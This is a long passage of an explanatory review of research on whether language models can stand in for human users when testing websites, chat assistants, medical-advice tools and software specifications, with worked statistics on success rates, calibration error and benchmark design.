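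When GPT-4.1 answered for the whole sample, it did as well without the details in the description, and its clicks did not differ significantly. The spread of clicks in the main condition therefore seems to come from asking the model to divide up a crowd, rather than from telling it who was in the crowd.

The researchers also changed two settings that control how random a model's output is. Temperature makes unlikely words more or less probable, and top-p limits the choice to the most probable ones. Reducing either from 1 to 0.2 had no significant effect on the clicks. They did not try temperatures above 1, so more randomness might still help.

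GPT-5.2, OpenAI's latest model at the time, spread its clicks more widely than GPT-4.1. The paper's text describes GPT-5.2's entropy as still significantly below people's, but the table doesn't mark that gap as significant. The other improvements in the table's first two rows were too small to distinguish from chance, but with only 45 tasks, a modest improvement could easily go undetected. Turning off GPT-5.2's reasoning made no significant difference to its clicks. In a few tasks, GPT-5.2 spread its clicks over more task-related elements without matching people's choices any better. This made the simulated crowd look more believable, which could make the results more misleading.

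Participants had also answered follow-up questions, on which GPT-5.2 did worse. Its answers to multiple-choice and rating questions differed significantly from people's in 62% of cases, compared with 45% for GPT-4.1. Simulated participants tended to answer positively whatever the question. When asked whether they had noticed an important piece of information, they leaned towards yes, so a designer would learn little about whether people overlook it. Some complained about loading speed, although the test used a still picture. After one task mentioned a family making plans, some praised the page as "family-friendly", which no real participant did.

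All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, a company that sells a platform for research with human participants, and the twelve tests came from its customers. They declare no competing interests, but the company would benefit if designers distrusted simulated users. The prompts are public but the data are private, so outsiders can't recheck the results. The comparison is fairly favorable to GPT, which was given the list of clickable elements and a description of the real sample. The interpretation is more open to dispute, because Kuric and colleagues "firmly conclude" that models can't be relied on for longer tasks either, without having tested any longer tasks. In a longer task, a person can recover from a bad first click, as several of Zhong and colleagues' participants did, so first clicks and completion rates may not be equally hard to predict.

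### An earlier, more favourable result

SimUser, a 2024 tool, is often cited as evidence that simulated users work. It used one GPT-4 agent to describe an app and another to play a user with a given background. Zhong and colleagues cite it as identifying 80% of the usability issues that 48 people raised. These 24 students and 24 older adults tried two versions of a simple running app on a smartwatch.

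SimUser's output matched 80% of the 2,875 labels that coders gave to what people said and did, which covered more than usability issues. Nearly half of the labels described how people looked at the screen and what they pressed, such as holding down a red button to end a run, and SimUser matched 93% of these. It matched 68% of the labels for comments on the app's content, layout, controls, feedback and navigation (79% for the older adults and 58% for the students). The students had more experience with similar products and more ideas about gestures and other controls, and SimUser often missed those ideas.

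This scoring method also doesn't penalise extra output. About 45% of SimUser's feedback matched nothing people had mentioned. Some of it was useful, such as a request for emergency help from a simulated user with high blood pressure, but a designer would have to go through all of it. Kuric and colleagues call SimUser's results mixed and say it missed much of the difference between groups of users.

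SimUser offers a little evidence on ranking designs, which neither of the other studies tested. Both people and SimUser preferred the version of the watch app with stronger contrast, larger text and clearer icons. But this was a single pair of designs with obvious differences, so it doesn't show that simulated users can choose between two reasonable drafts.

### Comparing models with expert inspectors

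Designers can also ask a model to list an interface's faults without pretending to use it. Experts do this in a heuristic evaluation, where they check screens against general principles, such as keeping users informed about what the system is doing. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) compared GPT-4 with experienced designers, five designers per app, on screenshots of a rental app and a language-learning app. GPT-4 found 73% of the known problems in one app and 77% in the other. The five designers together found 57% and 63%, and a single designer found about 18%. The designers also found fewer problems as they went from task to task, while GPT-4's performance held steady.

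GPT-4 raised many more false alarms than the designers. The researchers judged that 95 of its reports, about a third, were not problems, compared with nine, or 6%, of the designers' reports. Some of GPT-4's false alarms came from misreading the screenshots, such as when it criticised the phone's own Wi-Fi icon as if it were part of the app. GPT-4 found nine of the 14 most severe problems and the designers found ten, a difference too small to mean much.

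The percentages somewhat overstate how well GPT-4 did. Zhong and colleagues built the list of known problems by combining all the valid ones that GPT-4, the designers and five research assistants had reported. Any problem that only GPT-4 found therefore raised GPT-4's score and lowered the designers'.

In *Will AI also replace inspectors?*, Campos, Marques and Nakamura (2025) also pooled the findings, but the models did less well. Four experts, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash inspected 16 screenshots of a hospital system for monitoring sick children. Of 127 defects, the experts together found 72, Gemini 55 and GPT-4o 52, though each model found more than any one expert. About 92% of the experts' reports were valid, compared with 82% to 83% of the models'. Many of the false alarms concerned things that a screenshot can't show, such as whether a form would reject an impossible date.

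The two models together found only 33 of the experts' 72 defects, but they added 55 that no expert had reported. Campos and colleagues conclude that models are better used alongside inspectors than instead of them. That seems right if someone has time to check the added defects. Experts' lists, however, are also only predictions about users. *Avenir-UX*, which describes a system for testing websites with agents, cites a comparison across 30 interfaces in which models matched people's overall judgments moderately well but were weaker on ease of use.

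MeasuringU came closer to real use with a six-minute recording of someone trying to book a table at a sushi restaurant on OpenTable. Four researchers watched it and listed nine problems between them. For example, typing "Denver" into the search field erased the participant's earlier choice of sushi. MeasuringU also gave the recording to ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash four times each. Over all its runs, ChatGPT found five of the nine problems and Gemini found four. Together they found six, and they listed eleven others that none of the researchers had listed. MeasuringU had not yet worked out which of the eleven were real.

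The models missed a third of the problems, even though they could see the user's trouble on the screen and didn't have to imagine a user. However, the test used one recording of one person, and three of the four researchers had less than a year's experience. The fourth researcher's judgment determined which problems counted as real.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UXBENCH*, judge a model's criticism by whether it leads to a better page. Eight models explored 41 small websites and wrote a report on each. They had to try out the controls before they could stop exploring. A separate coding agent then used the report to repair the site, and GPT-5.4 Mini scored the result from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clear navigation and recovery from errors. The original sites averaged 3.27, and the repairs raised this by 0.14 to 0.22 points, depending on which model wrote the report. Six people with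 design or front-end experience then rated the repaired pages without knowing which model's report had been used for each. Their ratings broadly agreed with the automated scores, though they ranked some models differently.

These gains are small, and they come from the report and the coding agent together. They suggest that a model can give useful criticism even if it is a poor stand-in for a user. But the reviewers in Wang and colleagues' study rated the pages rather than attempting tasks on them, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether more people could complete those tasks after the repairs.

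## Testing chat assistants with simulated users

An app shows much the same screens to everyone, but a chat assistant has to respond to whatever its user writes. Testing one with simulated users therefore takes two models, one to play a customer or patient and one to act as the assistant under test. The success rate is meant to measure the assistant, but it also depends on how easy the simulated user makes the task. If simulated customers explain themselves better than real ones, the rate will be too high.

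### How τ-bench scores a conversation

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The simulated customer gets private instructions. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no keyboard has the right switches, lighting and size, they want to exchange only the thermostat. The assistant has to learn what the customer wants from the conversation. It has tools for looking up and changing orders, and a policy on what it may do.

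Afterwards, a program compares the shop's database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. The two must match exactly, so an assistant that exchanges the thermostat correctly but orders the wrong keyboard fails the task. The program also searches the assistant's messages for any facts the customer needed, such as the total refund.

The benchmark also measures reliability with pass^k, the chance that the assistant succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. In the airline results published with the *τ-bench* code, GPT-4o had a 42% chance of succeeding on a single attempt and a 20% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. If every task had the same 42% chance, four successes in a row would happen only 3% of the time (0.42⁴). GPT-4o must therefore have succeeded reliably on some tasks and rarely on others, which its average doesn't show.

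Two research teams have replaced the simulated customer with real people. Both used the original benchmark, in which audits have since found faulty tasks and scoring errors. These faults affect the absolute success rates but matter less when comparing people with simulated customers on the same tasks.

### Success with people and with simulated customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the US to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three people per task. They also ran the tasks with 31 models as the customer. The assistant, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%.

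That top figure is one of many, so a typical simulated customer would overstate success by less than 14 points. The human figure may also be too low, because participants were following a script, and someone who overlooked a line could fail a task that a real customer, who knows what they want, would pass. But the researchers also had GPT-5 screen out conversations in which participants played the part badly. In a trial on 51 conversations, it rejected six of the 40 that a researcher considered good. The screening may have removed some of the messy behaviour of real customers, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

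Developers had trained four of the 31 models to imitate users or write more like people. The assistant did worse with these four than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the models' trouble following the task instructions rather than to realism. Newer trained models can sound more convincing. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (Veyret, Brabant and colleagues, 2026), volunteers judged one small model's support chats nearly as realistic as real ones.

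The same assistant can score very differently depending on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant and changed only the customer model. Across the 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Seshadri and colleagues also tested people. With participants in the US, the assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time, about five points below its 50.0% success rate with simulated customers on the same 18 tasks. The simulated rate was 50.0% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They ran all 115 tasks five times each with a simulated customer, then picked three tasks at each level of success, from zero successful runs to five. The chosen tasks were harder on average than the full set, so the 45.2% is not comparable with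 the 67% to 76% above.

Neither study shows whether simulated customers would pick the better of two assistants, because people used only one assistant in each. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) provides some evidence on this. It trained assistants on different simulated users and then tested them with people. The assistants showed the same kind of shortfall with people as with simulated users that weren't used in training. Someone comparing assistants would therefore do well to use several simulated users and exclude any used to train one of the assistants.

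### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

Zhou and colleagues counted certain words and patterns in the customers' messages. GPT-4o, one of the simulated customers, differed from people in several ways:

| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

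In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for identification, the human participant typed just a name and postcode, got an error, and tried again with a username. The participant wasn't sure which order it was when asked. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in a full sentence, mentioned unprompted that it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message. It took three turns, compared with eight for the human participant.

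The participant and GPT-4o also reacted differently when the assistant made a mistake. In an airline task, the assistant opened a reservation that wasn't the New York to Chicago trip the customer wanted to change. The participant bluntly rejected it, saying twice that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right one, and told the assistant to add three bags to another reservation, which wasn't the Chicago trip either. A customer who goes along with mistakes like these makes the task easier for the assistant.

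Outside customer service, simulated users also tend to ask for everything at once. Wang, Geng and colleagues' *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones about planning trips, planning meals, choosing gifts and learning a skill. People more often built up a plan step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The assistants and tasks weren't identical for the two groups, which may explain some of the difference.

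Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the assistant in an "easy mode". The explanation is sensible, but they didn't change one behaviour at a time to see which ones raise success. Some of the differences, such as GPT-4o's extra hedging, should make the assistant's job harder. I guess that early, complete information matters most, but we can't tell from the word counts.

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, to determine who caused the failures. They blamed the assistant alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones, and the customer alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. A team that worked only from simulated failures would probably focus on the assistant's own errors and give too little attention to misunderstandings, which an assistant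 could reduce by confirming details before acting. Some of the human errors, though, will again have come from participants misreading their script.

### Comparing success at each level of difficulty

To check whether the assistant finds the same tasks hard with simulated users as with people, Seshadri and colleagues adapted expected calibration error (ECE), which researchers normally use to check whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Their version is

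ECE = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the assistant's success rate with people on tasks at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its rate with simulated users on the same tasks, and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. Suppose there are only two levels:

| | Share of attempts | Success with people | Success with simulated users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 0.4 | 35% | 20% | 15 points |
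| Easy tasks | 0.6 | 70% | 80% | 10 points |

People and simulated users have the same overall success rate, 56%, but the simulated users make the hard tasks look too hard and the easy ones too easy. These errors cancel out in the overall rate but not in the expected calibration error (ECE), which is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = 12 points.

The US results had an ECE of 15.1 points, although the averages were only about five points apart. The assistant succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks it had always failed with the simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on the tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five.

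Part of this error probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. If the assistant would succeed at a task with the simulated customer 20% of the time in the long run, it still has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the 0% group. If the researchers ran both groups with simulated customers again, the assistant would succeed at some tasks in the 0% group and fail at some in the 100% group. When they re-ran the tasks with an instruction to be less polite, 11 of the 18 moved to another difficulty level. The instruction may explain some of those moves, but chance must explain others. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing tasks with one set of simulated runs and comparing people with a fresh set. Zhou and colleagues reduced it by basing difficulty on the average across all their simulated customers.

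### Dialect, age and country

Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In the US, they compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups had about 40 people, but the group of the oldest AAVE speakers had 22. Each person did four tasks.

| Age | Success, Standard American | Success, AAVE | ECE, Standard American | ECE, AAVE |
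|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The assistant succeeded less often with AAVE speakers at every age, and the gap was widest among the oldest participants. After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English as for AAVE speakers. A company that tested only with the simulated customer would have seen a single success rate of 50%, which is about right for Standard American English speakers but more than ten points too high for AAVE speakers.

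Dialect itself may not have caused the gap, since the groups also differed in race and possibly in other ways. Their messages were about equally long and polite. The clearest difference was that with AAVE speakers, the assistant more often took the right kind of action but got the details wrong (39.0% of conversations, against 25.2%), for example by exchanging an item for the wrong replacement.

The ECE figures for single age groups are less reliable. ECE adds up the gaps without letting positive and negative ones cancel, so chance alone pushes it above zero. Forty people doing four tasks each make about 27 attempts at each difficulty level, and a success rate based on 27 attempts is typically off by about seven points. A group that matched the simulated customer perfectly could still have an ECE of around seven. The overall difference between 11.7 and 20.3 is more reliable because it is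 based on more people, but it partly duplicates the difference in success rates.

The same applies to the other countries, where all participants were aged 18 to 34. The assistant succeeded 46.2% of the time in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city lowered the ECE by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya. With groups this small, both changes could be mostly noise.

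### Scoring how closely a simulated user resembles people

Zhou and colleagues combined six comparisons into one score, the User-Sim Index. Four cover behaviour: communication style (D1), how much information customers give and when (D2), how they ask questions and express doubt (D3), and how they react to errors (D4). Each of these averages several measures, such as the share of polite messages. If a measure is M for the model and H for people, its score is

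100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For polite messages, GPT-4o had 49.0% and people had 15.3%, which gives a score of 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. A perfect match would score 100.

The fifth part is ECE, here written as a fraction rather than in points. The sixth, Eval, compares the ratings that the model and people gave the assistant after the conversation. It is 100 × (1 − the average gap between the ratings), with all ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The index is the average of the six:

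User-Sim Index = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulated customer, scoring 76.0. A realistic maximum is 92.7, which people scored when the researchers compared one group of participants with another.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Questions and doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
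| Success by difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the assistant | 97.4 | 74.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 lost most of its points on style and ratings and came fairly close to people on success. For other models, the index is a poorer guide to how closely success rates match those of people. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an index of only 61.9, but its ECE of 0.086 was almost as low as the 0.081 between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a much better index, 73.5, but twice the ECE, 0.172. ECE is therefore the first measure to check when estimating a success rate. The full index is more useful when the conversations themselves need to be realistic, for example to train an assistant.

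A more capable model doesn't necessarily simulate a customer more realistically. The researchers compared the index with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Higher-rated models were reliably better at simulating customers only within OpenAI's GPT series. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Upgrading the simulated user to the latest model could make a test less realistic, and would make new results hard to compare with old ones.

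Zhou and colleagues then tried to fix this by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and emotional language fell by about half even though the prompt asked for frustration. The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6, and ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This was one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might work. Still, the result shows that a tester who rewrites the prompt has to measure the success rates again, not just check that the simulated customer sounds less polite.

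### When the automatic score and the customer disagree

So far, success has meant passing the database check. Zhou and colleagues also asked their participants whether the assistant had completed the task. In 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, the participant thought the assistant had succeeded. In a third of those that passed, the participant thought it had failed or only partly succeeded. The association between the check results and the participants' judgments was 0.168, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

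The researchers take this mainly as a weakness of the automatic score, which accepts one final state and may reject another reasonable solution. But participants couldn't see the database, so someone whose refund went to the wrong card might leave the chat satisfied and discover the mistake later. Sometimes both verdicts make sense. If a customer asks for something the policy forbids, an assistant that refuses and explains why has done its job and usually passes the check, but the customer still hasn't got what they came for.

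Participants rated efficiency, smoothness and overall performance almost the same whether the conversation had passed or failed the database check. Passing is therefore poor evidence that customers were happy, though it is reasonable evidence that the assistant did what the task required.

Ratings from a model don't fill this gap well. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, it scored task completion slightly lower than people did but the experience much higher. Its average rating was more than a full step higher on a three-step scale for how human the assistant seemed, and 0.83 of a step higher on a five-step scale for willingness to use the assistant again.

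### Medical advice with and without a human user

A person with a headache may not know which of their symptoms matter, unlike a customer in τ-bench, who knows what they want. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to choose the right level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) without being told which. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

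The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them. The control group chose the level of care about as well as the people with a model, and was better at naming relevant conditions.

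The conversations show where the information got lost:

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

In conversation, the models named a relevant condition much less often, partly because people didn't tell them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and only seven of those 16 people added more symptoms later. In one pair of conversations about bleeding around the brain, both participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised one participant to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

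The second loss came after the models answered, when people had to decide which suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. People weren't much good at picking the right ones, since 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct.

The ranking of the models is also unreliable. Command R+ did worst when tested alone and best in conversation, although the differences in conversation are within the margin of error. A company using the written scenarios to choose between these models could easily have picked the wrong one.

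*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a "preformulation gap" in medical benchmarks. The benchmarks start from a case that someone has already put into clear words, while doctors do much of that work themselves by asking questions. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's account were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

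### How well simulated patients predicted the human results

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They told the model that it had no medical knowledge, should use everyday language, and must not invent symptoms. It went through each of the ten scenarios ten times with each assistant, for 300 conversations in total.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, well below the 94.9% for the models alone, so having to describe the symptoms in a chat did make the task harder. But real people did far worse, and the simulation reproduced at most a little over half of the drop seen with them. Telling a model that it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove the knowledge, and GPT-4o may have used that knowledge to pick out the important symptoms or recognise the right answer.

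The simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one, so repeating each combination added very little information. The paper reports that the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, plus or minus 5.6 points, but that margin assumes the 300 conversations are independent. If each combination effectively supplies only one result, there are 30 results, and the margin for new scenarios of the same kind is closer to 18 points.

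To see whether the simulation at least identified the difficult scenarios, the researchers fitted a line for each assistant, predicting people's accuracy on a scenario from the simulated patients' accuracy. The slopes, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of care | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
| Relevant conditions | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

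With a slope of 0.33, a scenario on which simulated patients did ten points better was only about three points easier for people, whereas a slope of 1 would have made it ten points easier. If every simulated patient got one scenario right and another wrong, the expected difference for people would be just 33 points. For naming conditions, the simulated results gave no visible indication of which scenarios people would find hard.

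Each line is fitted to only ten scenarios, so the intervals are wide. For choice of care, only the GPT-4o slope is clearly above zero. For conditions, a modest positive relationship remains possible. All six intervals exclude a slope of 1. A simulation with a low slope could still rank scenarios correctly, because people's results could follow the same order over a narrower range. But when nearly every simulated score is 0% or 100%, the simulation can only sort scenarios into two groups, and a designer wouldn't know which of the low-scoring scenarios to work on first.

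### Newer medical models

Bean and colleagues collected their human data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now old. Current models have more medical knowledge and may be better at prompting users for missing symptoms, so the 34.5% shouldn't serve as an estimate for today's assistants.

Tests of newer models have often left out the human user, the source of the earlier problems. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*. They found no overall improvement in advice on where to seek care, though the newer reasoning models were better at recognising when people could look after themselves. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* also used prepared cases, rather than members of the public describing their symptoms,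 to test a health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026.

A trial with medical students had a much better result than Bean and colleagues' trial. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on cases of joint and immune diseases. Those with a language model found the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. This suggests that people with some medical training can benefit greatly from a model's medical knowledge. The students probably knew better which details to give the model and which suggestions to take seriously, the two steps at which members of the public in Bean and colleagues' trial lost most of the benefit of the models' knowledge.

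## Testing specifications by whether an agent completes the task

Testing a software specification, unlike testing a chat assistant, doesn't require a simulated user, because the agent works from a fixed text and a program checks the result. Attempts are therefore easy to score, and software supplies the largest body of data on how agents handle written instructions.

### How hidden tests score an attempt

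Many of these attempts use tasks from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, or follow its format. Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue, a written bug report or feature request. The issues come from 12 open-source Python projects, whose developers have since resolved them. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The agent never sees the tests, and an attempt succeeds only if it passes all of them. Some tests fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix, while the rest pass both before and after, so they catch edits that break something else.

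Anyone with a specification can copy this procedure by writing tests for the behaviour they want, hiding them from the agent, running the agent on the specification several times and counting the successes. The success rate is only as reliable as the tests, because they stand in for the author's intentions.

### What predicts success from one task to the next

If clear wording were the main reason agents succeed, clearly worded issues should have higher success rates. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, looked for such patterns in public records of one agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B, which had attempted 45,769 tasks from 1,553 projects an average of 4.8 times each.

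They computed 54 features of each task. Thirteen describe the reference solution (the edit that correctly resolves the issue), such as the number of separate places it changes. Fourteen describe the codebase, such as its number of files. The other 27 describe the wording of the issue, such as the number of pronouns per sentence. They then used these features in a statistical model to predict whether the agent would solve the task at least once.

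The predictions had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.863, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen unsolved one. Suppose three solved tasks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unsolved tasks score 0.5 and 0.2. The solved task scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a solved and an unsolved task, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

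| Features used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Wording only | 0.599 |
| Codebase only | 0.839 |
| Reference solution only | 0.846 |
| Reference solution and codebase | 0.861 |
| All | 0.863 |

The most influential features were the number of lines the solution deletes, the number of separate blocks it edits and the average distance between those blocks. Failure was more likely when any of these was higher or when the codebase had many top-level folders. Adding information about wording to a model that already used the solution and the codebase barely improved its predictions.

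Wording seemed to matter more for tasks of middling difficulty. At least one wording feature was among the five largest influences on the predicted chance of success in 70.3% of the 575 tasks whose prediction was near the average of 68.5%, compared with 26.8% of the easiest tasks and 6.8% of the hardest. But half of the 54 features describe wording, so five drawn at random would include at least one 97% of the time, which is more often than in any of the three groups. Even in the middle group, the largest wording influence was typically only 40% as large as the largest influence from the solution or codebase. In one task from that group, the issue's many prepositional phrases lowered the predicted chance of success by about four percentage points.

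These results don't show that clear writing is unimportant. The agent solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt and 32.5% on none, which leaves little room to detect an effect of wording in the success rate. The wording features are also crude, because they count constructions that can cause ambiguity, and context often settles the meaning, as Al-Haque and Johnson point out. None directly measures whether the issue leaves out something the agent needs. The study also covers only one agent and compares different tasks rather than different descriptions of the same task.

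### Changing only the text

A tester can isolate the effect of the text by changing only the wording and keeping the task, the tests and the agent the same. Suppose a specification describes a program that exports a customer list, and one sentence tells the developer to leave out closed accounts. An agent succeeds in 40 of 50 runs with the full text (80%) and in 25 of 50 without that sentence (50%). Since nothing else changed, the sentence raised this agent's success rate by about 30 percentage points.

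The same 30-point gap would be hard to interpret if the agent had succeeded 80% of the time on the export program and 50% on a billing program, because the billing specification could be worse or billing could be a harder task.

The 95% margin on the 30-point drop is about 18 points either way with 50 runs of each version, but about 40 points with ten, so ten runs can't rule out that the sentence made no difference. Running a third version that rewords the text without changing its meaning also helps, because if success drops there too, the missing sentence may not be the cause.

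In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) applied this design to short programming exercises. They removed the goal, removed a technical condition such as the sort order, or replaced a precise term with a vague one. GPT-4o solved 89.02% of the exercises when the researchers supplied the missing information and 8.94% without it. They corrected mismatched function names before scoring, so the model didn't fail just for using the wrong name. However, reviewers checked that no one could solve the rewritten exercises without making assumptions, and the very low score is partly a result of that check.

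Milder changes have much smaller effects. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, wrote four ambiguous versions of each of 1,304 exercises and ran six models five times on each version, using the original tests. Success on a single attempt fell by an average of 7.22 points. On the exercises from HumanEval, a collection that ClarEval also used, GPT-4 lost between 4 and 13 points, whereas GPT-4o lost 80 in ClarEval. The models differ, but most of the gap probably comes from how much each team removed. The size of a drop therefore depends on the edit as well as the agent, so it can't be compared between studies.

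When Yang and colleagues introduced ambiguity into the exercises from another collection, GPT-4 lost 27 to 32 points whichever kind they used, while the other five models lost about ten at most. A drop that large and uniform may have a cause other than ambiguity, so a harmless rewording is a useful control.

These exercises are small and the models are old. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested current models on 100 tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each job had paid at least $4,000. The agent had to build the software and pass every acceptance test under three conditions:

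| Tasks passed | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Client's opening request only | 6% | 5% |
| Opening request, then questions to a simulated client | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Supplying the complete requirements raised Luna's success rate by 69 percentage points, so missing information still causes failures even with better models. Luna still failed a quarter of the tasks when given the complete requirements, probably because the software was hard to build.

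The opening requests could also leave out interface details, such as how to start the program and how to format its output. The tests depend on these details, so an agent could build roughly what the client wanted and still fail. Some of the 69 points may therefore reflect these missing details rather than misunderstood business needs.

### Filling the gaps from the code or general knowledge

If the success rate stays high after the tester removes a requirement from the specification, the requirement may still be necessary, because the agent may have found it somewhere else.

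*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 software issues, presented both in full and as short summaries. GPT-4o wrote the summaries and was told to make them too abstract for an agent to solve the issue. In a third version, the agent got the summary but could question a simulated user who had the full issue. All six models did worst with the summary alone, better when they could ask questions, and best with the full issue. The comparison probably overstates the value of the issue's own wording, because the full version also included the developers' discussion.

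Some agents nevertheless solved issues from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the codebase at length and tried several solutions, which cost so much that the researchers ran it on only 100 of the 500 summaries. Qwen 3 Coder relied more on knowledge from its training. For an issue about how a program should interpret two-digit years, it used internet standards and common practice to conclude that the existing cut-off was wrong and guess the right fix.

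ClarEval's exercises had no surrounding code to search, which may be another reason for its very low scores. A tester who wants to know what the text alone conveys should remove any code, examples and old documents that contain the answer. But if the real readers will have the same codebase, removing it makes the test too strict. A developer who knows the project may fill in the missing details as easily as the agent, while a new colleague may not know where to look.

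SWE-Clar checks more directly whether an agent has learned the requirements. After the agent questioned the simulated client, the researchers started two separate runs from the same conversation. In one, the agent built the software, and in the other, it answered questions about 512 individual requirements. When the agent answered correctly, its code passed the tests for that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. When it answered wrongly or gave no real answer, its code still passed 34% to 68% of the time. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned the requirement from what it was told. The questions are easy to add and also work with human readers.

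### Remembering or looking up the solution

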